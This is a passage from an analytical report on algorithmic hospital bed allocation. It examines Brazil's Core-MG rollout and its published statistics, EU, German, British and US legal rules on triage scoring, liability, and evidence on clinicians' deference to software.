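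On 9 June the city of Juiz de Fora brought its own public civil action against the state. The city's hospitals provide specialised care for the whole south-east of Minas Gerais, so a fault in the allocation system can quickly fill them with patients from elsewhere. According to *Sistema SUSFácil gera embate entre Prefeitura de Juiz de Fora e Estado* (2026), the city claimed that the state had not migrated the data properly, which made queues harder to manage, and that more patients were arriving outside the usual channels. It asked the court to order the state to restore the normal flow of patients and investigate the operational and financial effects of the change.

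Zanella (2026), in *PJF move ação civil pública contra nova central estadual de regulação*, reports the city's lawsuit alongside the death of a mother of twins from the small town of Mar de Espanha during a search for a neurological intensive-care bed. This case is separate from the psychologist's death.

#### The hearing on 1 July

The state legislature's human rights committee held a public hearing on Core-MG about six weeks after the launch. Bella Gonçalves, the deputy who requested it, complained that the government had not presented tests showing that the system was safe. None of the state's announcements mentions a pre-launch trial in which physicians compared the system's classifications with their own, although the records in SUSfácil would have made one fairly easy.

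The prosecutor Josely Ramos Pontes said that Core-MG had inconsistent information about which treatments each hospital was authorised to provide, so it could direct patients to hospitals without the necessary specialists. Airton Carlos da Silva, a regulating physician who used to coordinate SUSfácil in the Belo Horizonte region, said that this had already happened. Such an error can harm a patient even if her severity score is accurate, because she has to wait for another transfer.

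Da Silva also said that regulating physicians had taken no part in developing the system and had received too little training. Pontes reported that hospitals had trouble registering people without identity documents. Lopes replied that the system allows hospitals to register them and promised to look into the reports. If Pontes is right, the problem affects some of the poorest patients, such as homeless people, and waiting times would not reflect it because patients whom hospitals cannot register never join the queue.

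Prosecutors also complained that they could not see some indicators, including the number of patients who had died while waiting for a bed. They had been used to more access. An earlier agreement with the health department (SES-MG), the *Termo de Cooperação Técnica*, was meant to give them information about requests and transfers in SUSfácil. The health workers' union asked for the state's court of accounts to audit the estimated 23 million reais that the government had spent on Core-MG.

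#### From complaints to partial improvement

Municipalities around Passos, in the south-west of the state, had similar difficulties. On 30 June the local newspaper, Folha da Manhã, reported complaints about slow transfers and about patients being sent to distant cities when the municipalities said suitable care was available nearby. The state says Core-MG prioritises hospitals close to the patient's home whenever they have a compatible bed. Both accounts can be true if the system has incorrect information about nearby hospitals.

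By 25 August the situation had improved, according to a Folha da Manhã follow-up with four of the municipalities. They mostly credited better communication with the state centre. But severely ill patients, orthopaedic patients and those who needed complex treatment still faced long waits, and hospitals were crowded. This would be expected if better software and more practised staff had removed some delays but specialised beds were still scarce. However, the newspaper surveyed only four town halls and did not measure waiting times.

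### The state's figures for the first month

On 19 June the state announced that Core-MG had regulated the admission of more than 120,000 people in its first month. It also reported that daily requests had risen from about 2,500 to about 4,500, the average wait for admission had fallen, and there had been 36 per cent fewer deaths than in the same period of 2025. The announcement does not contain enough information to show that the software caused the reduction in deaths.

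#### Requests and admissions

The number of people in a state who urgently need a bed does not normally rise by 80 per cent in a month, so much of the increase must come from a change in what the system counts. The state's own figures also suggest this, because it reported that SUSfácil had regulated over 1.1 million patients in 2024, about 3,000 a day, but now gives the old average as 2,500.

Core-MG received an average of only 3,013 requests a day in its first days, according to the 2 June announcement. If that figure covers the first two weeks, the system must have received about 5,700 a day for the rest of the month to reach an average of 4,500. Either requests almost doubled again in early June, or the 4,500 average does not cover the whole month.

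Several changes could have added requests without adding urgent patients. Hospitals may have registered patients whom they used to transfer by telephone, or registered the same patient twice because the old data did not migrate. The state also planned to extend the platform from urgent to planned care, and by July journalists were describing Core-MG as a queue for appointments, tests and operations as well as admissions. The announcements do not break down requests by type, so it is unclear how much the mix of urgent and planned requests changed.

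The figure of 120,000 people is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Core-MG regulated 2,047 admissions a day in its first days, including patients who had moved over from SUSfácil. At that rate, it would have regulated about 63,000 in a month, so the 120,000 may include people who had asked for a bed but not yet got one.

#### Waiting times

A change in the mix of requests can shorten the average wait even if nobody gets a bed sooner. Suppose 2,500 urgent patients wait 48 hours on average, and the new system adds 2,000 simpler cases that wait 12 hours. The average for all 4,500 is then 32 hours, a third less than before, although the urgent patients wait as long as they did. The state did not publish the average wait under either system.

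#### Deaths

The announcement does not specify whether the state counted deaths among people waiting for a bed, deaths after admission, or both. Twelve days later, prosecutors complained that they could not see how many patients had died waiting.

The figures themselves are a further reason for doubt. If the number of deaths fell by 36 per cent while requests rose by 80 per cent, deaths per request fell by 64 per cent (1 − 0.64/1.8), a very large effect for a new way of ordering a queue. If the 36 per cent is instead a fall in the share of requests that ended in death, the extra requests alone could explain it. The same number of deaths spread over 4,500 requests instead of 2,500 would make that share 44 per cent lower.

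Even a real fall in deaths could have other causes. Lopes told the July hearing that the state had increased its intensive-care beds by 30 per cent in recent years, and any that opened after June 2025 would have helped patients under either system. Respiratory infections may have been milder than in 2025. The new system's count may also omit patients who requested a bed under SUSfácil and died after the changeover. Some patients who entered Core-MG in mid-June were still in hospital when the state published its figures, whereas the 2025 outcomes were complete.

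#### What a fair comparison would need

An evaluator would first have to count the same thing in both systems, with one record per patient and urgent requests only. The records would need to show how ill each patient was at the time of the request, using a measure such as SOFA that does not depend on Core-MG's own score. The evaluator could then compare patients from the same region who had similar illnesses and needed the same kind of bed.

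The results should include everyone who asked for a bed. If an analysis covers only patients who were admitted, it leaves anyone who died on the second day of waiting out of the average wait, which makes the system look faster. Better outcomes to report would be the share of patients who had a bed within 6, 24 and 72 hours, the share who died while waiting, and the share who died within 30 days of the request. Data from several earlier years would show how much these numbers normally vary, and a count of staffed beds would show how much of any improvement came from extra capacity.

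A gradual introduction would have made the comparison much more convincing. The state health council had proposed starting in regions with less demand, and the prosecutors also wanted a phased change. Regions still using SUSfácil would then have had the same flu season and state policies as those using Core-MG, so a difference between them would have been easier to attribute to the system. Instead, the health department switched the whole state at once. It could still release both systems' records with patients' identities removed, as Barreto and colleagues did with the RegulaRN data.

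## When the law treats a score as the decision

A regulating physician in Minas Gerais formally makes the final allocation, even if she approves every transfer in the order of the Core-MG scores. Under EU law, however, calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if somebody else relies on it heavily. The EU's highest court held this in 2023 in SCHUFA, a case named after the German credit agency that calculated the score.

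### A refused loan

*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned a woman who was refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA sent the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculates scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

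Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated. The score's effect was significant enough because lenders drew "strongly" on it and almost always refused applicants with a poor one.

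The court also worried about a gap in legal protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score. The lender would have to explain its refusal but could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

Such a score is therefore unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law that includes safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The safeguards must also let them give their view, contest the result and have a human intervene.

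### The same test for a bed queue

The court was deciding a credit case, so applying its reasoning to hospital beds is an inference. A European health authority might use software to score patients who need intensive care, while a doctor at a regional centre approves each transfer. The software would evaluate each patient's health automatically, and a long wait for intensive care would significantly affect the patient. Whether the score counts as a decision would then depend on how strongly the doctors draw on it.

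Suppose 200 beds open in a month and the doctors give 190 of them to the patient with the highest score. This resembles the lenders' almost automatic refusals, but the doctors might have chosen most of the same patients anyway. The authority could find out by asking the doctors to choose before they see the scores. If their first choice matches the program's in 150 cases and their final choice matches it in 190, they switched to its choice in 40 of the 50 disagreements. If their final choice matches it in 155, they switched in only five, and the authority could argue that they use their own judgement.

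The judgment sets no numerical threshold. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* interprets it as covering scores that play a determining role, even if other factors also count. *Who is making the automated decisions*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows, suggests that a score may fall outside Article 22 if its recipient relies heavily on other factors.

Beds differ from loans in several ways that could matter to a court:

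- **Rank.** A low credit score leads to a refusal whoever else applies. A patient's score has an effect only in comparison with other patients' scores, so the same score can bring a bed on a quiet day and a long wait on a busy one.
- **Human input.** If a doctor examines the patient and enters her own rating of severity, the rating is not automated. If a program calculates the score from test results, it is, however simple the formula. Article 22 could therefore apply to a fixed points protocol that involves no machine learning.
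- **Who holds the explanation.** A hospital that runs its own scoring program can be asked to explain it, so the gap that worried the court is smaller. It is wider when a state agency or a company calculates the score and a doctor elsewhere approves the transfer.
- **Health data.** Article 22 permits automated decisions based on health data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. Consent is a poor basis, because a patient who would lose her place in the queue by refusing has no free choice. The authority would probably need legislation.

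If the inference is right, a family that thought a score was too low could demand to know which factors produced it and ask a person to reconsider it. This would not give the patient a right to a bed. The judgment also does not apply in Brazil, which has its own data protection law.

### Which bed tools the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the developers and users of software that it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists the high-risk uses. Point 5(d), as quoted by artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" and systems that set priorities for sending out emergency services.

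The wording of point 5(d) is awkward, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, at one point takes it to mean software that dispatches triage systems, which makes little sense. In the draft's clearer examples, software that prioritises patients in an emergency department is high-risk, while software that estimates healing time for room and bed management falls outside point 5(d).

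The Act covers only AI, and its preamble excludes programs that merely carry out rules written by people. New York's ventilator guideline would probably not count as AI even if a computer applied it, but the decision tree from the Bronx probably would, because an algorithm learned its cut-offs from patient records.

According to the European Commission, a system's risk classification depends on the purpose its developer intends for it, and requiring a person, such as a doctor, to approve its output does not by itself make it low-risk.

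#### The exemption for preparatory tasks

Article 6(3) exempts some systems that Annex III would otherwise cover, including those that perform only a preparatory task for a human assessment. "Preparatory task" is much narrower than "precursor decision". The draft gives indexing, searching and linking documents as examples. A system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluates the individual case does not qualify. Another exemption, for narrow procedural tasks, is unlikely to cover a system that scores or ranks, because scoring and ranking involve a value judgement about the data.

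Despite the exemption, a system listed in Annex III is always high-risk if it profiles people, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate or predict things about them, such as their health. Calculating a severity score is profiling. A program that shows a doctor the patient's latest test results could be exempt, but one that uses them to predict the patient's risk of death could not.

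The draft also treats several programs as one system if together they materially influence a decision about an individual, so developers cannot avoid the rules by splitting a system into parts that look harmless. A forecast of length of stay that helps a bed manager plan tomorrow's operations is outside point 5(d). But if a triage program divides each patient's expected benefit by the same forecast, the forecast helps decide who gets intensive care, and the combined system is probably high-risk.

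| Tool | Probable status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated healing time for bed management | Outside point 5(d) | Example in the draft |
| Priority order in an emergency department | High-risk | Example in the draft |
| Ranking for urgent transfers to intensive care | High-risk | Inference from the emergency department example |
| Length-of-stay forecast used in that ranking | High-risk as part of the whole | Inference from the rule on combined systems |
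| Display of patients' measurements without a score | Exempt | Inference from an example about casualties at an emergency site |
| Priority order for planned admissions | Unclear | Inference from an example about home care |

The last row concerns point 5(a), which covers access to essential public services, including healthcare. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of official examples, classes as high-risk any software that helps local authorities ration home-care hours, because it influences access to care. A program that orders a public hospital's surgical waiting list does something similar, but the page does not mention hospital admissions.

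Triage software can also be high-risk under the AI Act because it is a medical device. Freyer, Mathias and colleagues (2026) explain in *The regulation of artificial intelligence in intensive care units* that decision support for intensive care usually falls into a device class that makes it high-risk. The exemption in Article 6(3) does not cover such devices.

#### Human oversight

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stay aware of automation bias. Hospitals must assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training and authority.

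A hospital could show that its oversight works by recording how long doctors spend on each case, how often they depart from the ranking, and whether they look at patients near the bottom. An override button alone would not be enough, because doctors who have less than ten minutes for each request, as the regulating physicians in Minas Gerais may, can seldom check a score against the patient's notes.

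Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a system listed in Annex III significantly affects them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the protection in Article 22 of the GDPR, this right does not depend on whether the decision was solely automated, so it could help a patient whose doctor reviewed the score.

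#### When the duties begin

The duties for systems listed in Annex III were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, so for now it is the more immediate constraint on a hospital's scoring program.

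### German triage law after two rulings

EU law regulates the software but does not determine which patient should get the bed. Germany tried to settle that question by statute after its Federal Constitutional Court ruled in favour of disabled people who feared doctors would pass them over in the pandemic.

In its order of 16 December 2021, the court held that parliament had violated the constitution's ban on disability discrimination by doing nothing to protect disabled people in a shortage of intensive care. Medical guidance at the time treated other illnesses and frailty as signs of a poor prognosis. The court accepted that doctors may select patients by their chance of surviving the current illness. But it saw a risk that doctors would assume a disability lowered that chance, or confuse short-term survival with life expectancy.

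The court left the remedy to parliament, which could set criteria, procedures such as a second doctor's assessment, or both. CBP's *Stellungnahme an das Bundesverfassungsgericht* (2024), a submission by a Catholic association of disability services, notes that the court required parliament to act without delay.

The resulting section 5c of the Infection Protection Act took effect on 14 December 2022 and made short-term survival the only criterion. Doctors could consider another illness only if it substantially reduced the patient's chance of surviving in the short term. If the two doctors who assessed the patients disagreed, a third joined them and the majority decided. When a disabled patient was involved, the doctors normally also had to consider the view of someone with relevant expertise. The law also barred doctors from reallocating occupied beds.

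Software could have informed this procedure by providing a calibrated forecast of short-term survival, which was the relevant criterion. Using a program to rank patients by life-years or length of stay would have broken the law, and no program could have taken the place of one of the two doctors.

#### The second ruling

Doctors challenged section 5c as an interference with their freedom to practise their profession. On 23 September 2025 the Constitutional Court declared the section incompatible with Article 12(1) of the constitution and void. The Bundesgesetzblatt, Germany's official law gazette, published the operative part of the order as *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025).

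According to *Federal Constitutional Court overturns triage regulation of the Infection Protection Act* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Heuking, such an interference can be permissible in principle, but the federation had no power to legislate for it. The federation may pass laws to combat infectious diseases, but the triage rules did not prevent infections, and the court classed them as "pandemic consequence law", the regional news site osna.fm reports. Two of the eight judges dissented.

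#### What applies now

Section 5c no longer binds doctors, but the states can pass their own rules. In November 2025, Germany's federal and state disability commissioners urged the states to agree on uniform rules (Beauftragte von Bund und Ländern für die Belange von Menschen mit Behinderungen, *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts*, 2025). Otherwise, a patient's protection could depend on which state she is treated in.

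The 2021 ruling still stands, and general criminal law applies. If a doctor has one free bed and two patients with equal claims, German law generally allows her to treat either. Taking a ventilator from a patient who still needs it is legally much riskier. Many criminal lawyers regard it as unlawful killing even when it saves somebody else, while others would accept it in a severe shortage. A German hospital using the Bronx decision tree would therefore be wise to keep a constraint against withdrawal, although the statute that required one no longer applies.

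### British courts and consistent procedures

British judges have mostly declined to say who should get scarce treatment. In *R v Cambridge DHA* (1995), a case about funding for a patient's treatment, the Court of Appeal held that a court cannot judge how to allocate a limited budget. *Tragic choices in intensive care during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Newdick, Sheehan and Dunn, 2020) concludes from this and later cases that patients have a right to a fair process but not to a particular treatment.

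In one of those cases, in April 2020, the High Court allowed University College London Hospitals to end a mental health patient's in-patient care to make room for patients with COVID-19. The judge reasoned that a hospital may have to decide whether patient A or patient B has the better claim to a bed. If it decides rationally and under a lawful policy that A has the greater clinical need or would benefit more, refusing B does not breach the human-rights ban on inhuman treatment, even if the refusal endangers B's life.

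The ruling accepts both need and benefit as grounds, although they can favour different patients. Patients A and B both needed the last intensive-care bed, but B would have gained more from it. A policy that gave the bed to B could be lawful, and so might another hospital's policy that gave it to A, provided each hospital had considered the relevant facts.

Newdick and colleagues call this procedural consistency, meaning that hospitals consider the same factors in the same way but may reach different results. They contrast it with outcome consistency, where the same facts always lead to the same result. They think outcome consistency is impossible in intensive care because doctors reasonably disagree about prognosis and values, and because the number of free beds changes. In their view, a formula only hides the difficulty "behind the algorithm".

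This part is the opinion of three scholars, but events in March 2020 support it. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which writes guidance for the NHS, recommended a nine-point frailty scale for decisions about critical care. Disability organisations objected, and the institute soon acknowledged that patients with the same score can be very different. Someone with a stable condition may need as much daily help as someone who is deteriorating.

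Newdick and colleagues would let a team of senior doctors place patients in high, medium and low priority groups and record the reasons. Their proposal resembles the three levels of severity that physicians in Minas Gerais used under SUSfácil. The state replaced those levels partly because regions gave equally ill patients different priority. A consistent procedure would not fully solve that problem, because two hospitals could follow it and still treat identical patients differently, which is hard to explain to the patient who doesn't get a bed.

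A British hospital could use a score as one factor in allocating beds. Its legal position would be weaker if it required doctors to follow the score in every case, because public bodies must remain willing to consider exceptions to their policies.

### American rules

In the United States, whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates bed-allocation software as a medical device depends largely on the software's purpose. Federal law excludes software that provides administrative support to a hospital. It also exempts some software that makes recommendations to clinicians, if they can review the basis for each recommendation and don't have to rely primarily on it. The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026, but guidance cannot change the test in the statute.

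Becker argued in 2021 that software for allocating resources falls well outside the definition of a device. One of her examples was a program that predicts which COVID-19 patients will deteriorate, used to allocate ventilators. Her claim now looks too broad, because Freyer and colleagues list COViage, a program that predicts respiratory decline in COVID-19 patients, among the devices they found in FDA records. They also expect a program that ranks all the patients in an intensive-care unit by their risk of deterioration to count as a medium-risk device. Such programs often don't qualify for the exemption for clinician support because they inform decisions that doctors have to make quickly.

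Discharge planning tools are more likely to be unregulated, but the status of tools that predict length of stay is unclear. Freyer and colleagues first class such predictions as purely administrative, then describe them as probable medical devices when a generative AI model makes them. The prediction is the same in both cases, so a hospital should not assume that a tool labelled "operations" is unregulated.

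#### The rule against discriminatory tools

A 2024 civil-rights rule from the Department of Health and Human Services applies to many programs that the FDA does not regulate. It prohibits health providers that receive federal money from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools". The term covers anything that supports clinical decisions, from a machine-learning model to a paper flowchart, so it would include SOFA. It does not cover purely administrative tasks such as managing buildings or stock.

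Since May 2025 providers have also had to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. In October 2025 a federal court struck down the parts of the rule on gender identity, but the section on decision tools remained in place at the end of that year.

The duty to search would have covered the version of the Bronx tree that used age. It might not have covered the Chicago discharge model, which used postcodes, or SOFA, which uses creatinine, because neither input is on the list. Using creatinine overstates the risk of some Black patients. The general ban on discrimination could still apply to both tools.

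### Liability for following or overriding a score

If a patient dies after a low score kept her waiting, her family may have a claim against the software's manufacturer, the hospital or the doctor. Freyer and colleagues distinguish two kinds of liability. A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even without being careless. Doctors, hospitals and manufacturers can be liable for negligence if they breached a duty of care and the breach injured the patient.

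#### Settled principles

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, expressly includes software. A hospital can also take on the developer's duties under the AI Act. If it buys a length-of-stay forecast designed for bed management and uses it to choose patients for intensive care, it has changed the software's intended purpose and can become the provider of a high-risk system.

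In England, the main test of whether a doctor was negligent comes from a 1957 case, *Bolam*. She is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have acted as she did, unless that practice has no logical basis. The test makes no special allowance for software, so neither following a recommendation nor overriding one determines by itself whether she was negligent. A court asks whether a competent doctor could have done the same with the information available.

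Suppose a patient's blood pressure has collapsed since the program last calculated her score. A doctor who can see this and still follows the old score may be negligent. If the doctor moves her ahead of a patient with a higher score and records the reason, the decision is in a strong legal position even if the other patient dies. It would be harder to defend if the favoured patient was a colleague's relative and the notes gave no medical reason.

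To succeed in an English court, a claimant must prove negligence and, normally, that proper care would more likely than not have prevented the death. Patient B's chance of survival was 50 per cent in intensive care and 10 per cent outside it. Of 100 patients like her who are refused a bed, 90 die, and intensive care would have saved 40 of them, assuming that it harms nobody who would otherwise have survived. The chance that the refusal caused a particular death is therefore 40 in 90, or 44 per cent, so the claim fails. If her chance of survival in intensive care had been 60 per cent, the figure would be 56 per cent and the claim could succeed.

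A hospital could thus wrongly refuse many patients like B and never have to pay their families, even though four in every ten refusals would cause a death. Some American states avoid this by allowing compensation for the lost chance itself. German law shifts the burden of proof to the doctor or hospital after a gross error in treatment.

#### Open questions

Courts have rarely had to apply these principles to triage software, so scholars are mostly predicting what they will do. Freyer and colleagues expect responsibility to be hardest to trace when one AI system coordinates several others, because a harmful result could come from any of the systems or from how they interact. They also report that doctors in Germany worry about their liability when they use AI.

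That worry could make doctors defer to a score, because they can point to the hospital's approved system if they follow it but have to justify a personal choice if they don't. Newdick and colleagues would spread the responsibility by having a triage team support clinicians and, if necessary, make the final allocation. They also want a proper record of every decision, including those that follow the usual criteria. If a hospital asks for reasons only when doctors override the software, it makes it easier to agree with the score and leaves no evidence that doctors who agreed had checked it.

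## Leaving bedside assessment to doctors and system-wide allocation to algorithms

Giving doctors and software different jobs could ease the pressure on doctors to follow a score for fear of liability. Kim's review of AI in emergency triage, in *Clinical and Experimental Emergency Medicine*, draws on the experience of the pandemic to propose that doctors keep the frontline assessment of each patient while algorithms assist with system-wide decisions, such as allocating beds and transferring patients. The proposal appears in a few sentences of the introduction and is not one of the review's findings, so it has to be judged on its reasoning and on evidence from elsewhere.

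### Why divide the work

According to Kim, medical ethics before COVID-19 justified triage on the assumption that emergency doctors would sort patients by severity. Severity gives little guidance when the emergency department and intensive care are both full and patients keep arriving, because several of them may be ill enough to need the same bed. Part of the argument is that leaving this choice to the staff who treat them adds to moral distress, the strain of having to act against one's own sense of what is right. If somebody else allocated the bed, a doctor would not have to choose between two of her own patients.

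The doctor would still have to tell one of the patients that they had been refused a bed, and might find it harder to defend a decision she had no part in. Kim's review of 27 papers found no clinical trial of AI triage. Every test of a triage model used existing records, so the review has no trial evidence that such software relieves anyone's distress.

A doctor knows her own patients but not who is waiting in other hospitals or which beds are about to open there, and Kim suggests that human judgement alone may not be enough for decisions on that scale. Some triage schemes in the pandemic already divided the work in a similar way, with staff assessing and scoring patients and the hospital system then applying further weights to allocate them.

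Critics objected that such schemes were too simple because a ranking based on one or two scores ignores a patient's background and special circumstances. People often find the result unacceptable even if the arithmetic is right. Kim sees AI as a promising answer because a program trained on many records can take more into account. In one of the reviewed studies, Bartenschlager and colleagues replaced a human-written German COVID-19 triage algorithm with machine-learning models and with hybrids of the two. The replacements were much better at identifying patients who would need intensive care. This addresses the complaint that simple scores predict badly, but it does not help a patient whose special circumstances are missing from the records, or who disputes how much they should count.

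### The doctor who knows the patient

Under this division, a doctor might spend an hour with a patient and then see everything she has learned reduced to a few fields on a form. She may lose control over whether the patient gets the bed.

Prochaska and Alfandre (2024) explain in *Artificial intelligence, ethics, and hospital medicine* that software can estimate a treatment's risks and benefits, but more data would not settle which risks are worth accepting, because that depends on the patient's values. Two patients in identical clinical circumstances may rightly be treated differently because one wants life-sustaining treatment and the other does not. A program given only their test results could hold a bed for someone who would refuse it.

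An algorithm can also lack practical facts about a patient. *Automation complacency* (Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a discharge algorithm that sends a patient home for physiotherapy although he cannot walk on level ground and has stairs at the entrance to his building and more up to his bedroom. The paper connects this example with a lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealthcare over an algorithm that allegedly chose the cheapest discharge plan consistently.

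A bedside doctor cannot see the patients her own patient would displace. Suppose five doctors in different hospitals each have a patient who needs the one free bed. If all five add a point to their patient's severity score, the order stays the same, but if only two do, one of their patients may get the bed ahead of someone sicker whose doctor scored honestly. Pressing for one's own patient is part of being a good doctor, but a system that rewards it will favour patients with insistent doctors.

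This reply is weaker against Prochaska and Alfandre's example than it first appears. Nobody else loses if a patient declines intensive care, and his doctor is the right person to report that decision. But when a doctor moves a patient up the queue, somebody she has never met moves down. The bedside doctor therefore has a strong claim to decide what the system records about her patient, but a much weaker claim to decide his place in the queue.

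### How far unaided decisions vary

The case for bedside control also depends on how reliably doctors judge who needs a bed. *Variation in Emergency Department Physician Admitting Practices and Subsequent Mortality* (Coussens and Ly, 2024) examined 2.1 million visits to 105 emergency departments run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. It compared 2,098 physicians with colleagues in the same department, adjusting for patients' age, sex and triage level and for the time and room of the visit. Physicians at the 90th percentile of admission rates for chest pain admitted 56.6 per cent of patients with that complaint, while those at the 10th percentile admitted 32.6 per cent. Which physician a patient saw explained 9.3 per cent of the variation in chest pain admissions, about twice as much as triage level did.

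The physicians who admitted more did not have sicker patients, judging by earlier illnesses, and their patients were no less likely to die in the following month or year. A larger share of the chest-pain patients they admitted left within 24 hours (31.0 against 24.8 per cent). Over the next 30 days, their chest-pain patients spent an average of 1.96 days in an emergency department or ward, compared with 1.54 for patients of the physicians who admitted least. Coussens and Ly acknowledge that admission may have benefits that death rates do not measure, such as reassurance. Nine in ten of the patients were men, and the study covers hospital admission in general rather than admission to intensive care.

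The variation between physicians does not seem to come from some of them favouring particular groups. In *Analysis of Consistency in Emergency Department Physician Variation in Propensity for Admission*, Khidir, McWilliams and colleagues (2021) used claims from Medicare, the American insurance programme mainly for older people. They found that physicians who admitted an unusually large share of their white patients also tended to admit an unusually large share of their Black patients, with a correlation of 0.98. However, average admission rates did differ by race, sex and poverty, and a comparison between physicians would not reveal a bias they all share.

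If an algorithm ranks patients using assessments by doctors and nurses, their disagreements will affect the ranking. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, nurses and physicians assigned the same triage level to only 53 per cent of about 1,500 children. The bedside doctor also decides whether to request a bed. *Variability of Intensive Care Admission Decisions for the Very Elderly*, a French study, found that only one in eight elderly emergency patients who potentially met the criteria for intensive care were admitted to it. Earlier research had reported much higher rates, perhaps because it left out the emergency doctors' decisions. An allocation program would also miss these decisions, since it can rank only patients for whom somebody has requested a bed.

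#### Free beds and hurried doctors

Occupancy also affects admission, though findings differ on how. *Triage of Patients Consulted for ICU Admission During Times of ICU-Bed Shortage* cites refusal rates of 24 to 57 per cent, with a full unit usually accounting for only a small share of refusals. Several earlier studies found that units with fewer free beds admit fewer and sicker patients, but the results of this New York study did not support that.

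*Impact of nonclinical factors on intensive care unit admission decisions* (Ramos, Ranzani and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment on how bed availability affects admission. In it, 125 Brazilian intensive-care physicians decided whether to admit patients described in written cases. A panel of eight doctors had already judged each patient suitable or unsuitable for intensive care. Bed availability in each case was randomised, so that beds were either plentiful or about to run out. Physicians admitted nearly all the suitable patients in both versions. For one unsuitable patient, the odds of admission were 2.47 times as high with three beds free as with one (95 per cent confidence interval 1.19 to 5.11). Overall, 42 per cent of physicians admitted this patient, so if the two groups were equal in size, the rates were roughly 52 per cent with three beds free and 31 per cent with one.

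Ramos and colleagues count these extra admissions as inappropriate, which is debatable. The panel assumed that beds were scarce when it judged the cases, and a patient who would gain little may still deserve a bed that nobody else needs.

The researchers also told some of the physicians to answer quickly and by intuition, while videos, sounds and a three-minute alarm distracted them. These physicians made no more inappropriate choices than the others (19.6 against 20.8 per cent). But the effect of free beds appeared only among them, with odds of admission 9.82 times as high when three beds were free, compared with 1.02 times in the undistracted group. Haste may therefore make doctors more likely to admit a patient because a bed is free. The evidence is weak, because only 59 per cent of the distracted group finished the questionnaire, against 83 per cent of the others. Those who finished also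 took about as long as everyone else, so it is doubtful that they felt much time pressure.

Physicians' choices also depended on how the question presented the options. They were more likely to give the last bed to a planned surgical patient when they had to choose between him and an urgent patient than when the bed was already reserved for him and they could cancel the reservation. Part of the difference may arise because the reservation version offered two urgent patients instead of one. Still, a program that displays candidates side by side could influence who gets the bed without recommending anyone.

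### Whether a final say catches mistakes

A hospital might hope to use software to make decisions about beds more consistent and rely on doctors to correct the software's errors. Much of the experimental evidence on whether clinicians notice such errors comes from studies of medical images, for which researchers know the right answer.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from 2026, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. To establish trust, the first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones.

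The AI's suggestions for those 12 mammograms were wrong, so readers could rate the images correctly only by overriding them. Very experienced readers did this more than twice as often as inexperienced readers. But even the best group got more than half of these images wrong, although readers had the final say on every image. The AI system was a fake with a high error rate, so the figures do not apply to any real product.

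Wrong advice did less damage in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of radiography. Correct AI feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, and incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8, or by 9.6 among students. If these effects were the same at any error rate, the software would improve average accuracy as long as it was wrong less than about 74 per cent of the time (13.4 / (13.4 + 4.8)). Its errors could still regularly harm some patients, and those patients may have something in common, like the Black patients whose risk SOFA overstates.

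*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations of an algorithm's recommendations do not reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that users defer more when a recommendation is harder to check. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* describes a randomised experiment in which a biased model made clinicians less accurate and explanations only partly helped. It recommends that doctors make their own assessment first, and that training include deliberately wrong recommendations.

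Hospitals cannot find out whether staff defer too much to AI just by asking them. Janhonen and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which nearly half of the errors clinicians made with AI assistance were linked to the AI misleading them, although every clinician interviewed denied having been misled. They use the term "decision substitution" for software that is sold as support but in practice makes the decision. In their view, this happens when nobody could check all the factors behind a recommendation in the time available, and pressure to work faster makes it more likely.

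### Overrides in a Swedish trial

Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, tested a risk score on real patients competing for scarce ambulances, a problem similar to allocating hospital beds. Two Swedish dispatch centres sometimes had several low-priority patients waiting when an ambulance became free, and had to decide who should get it.

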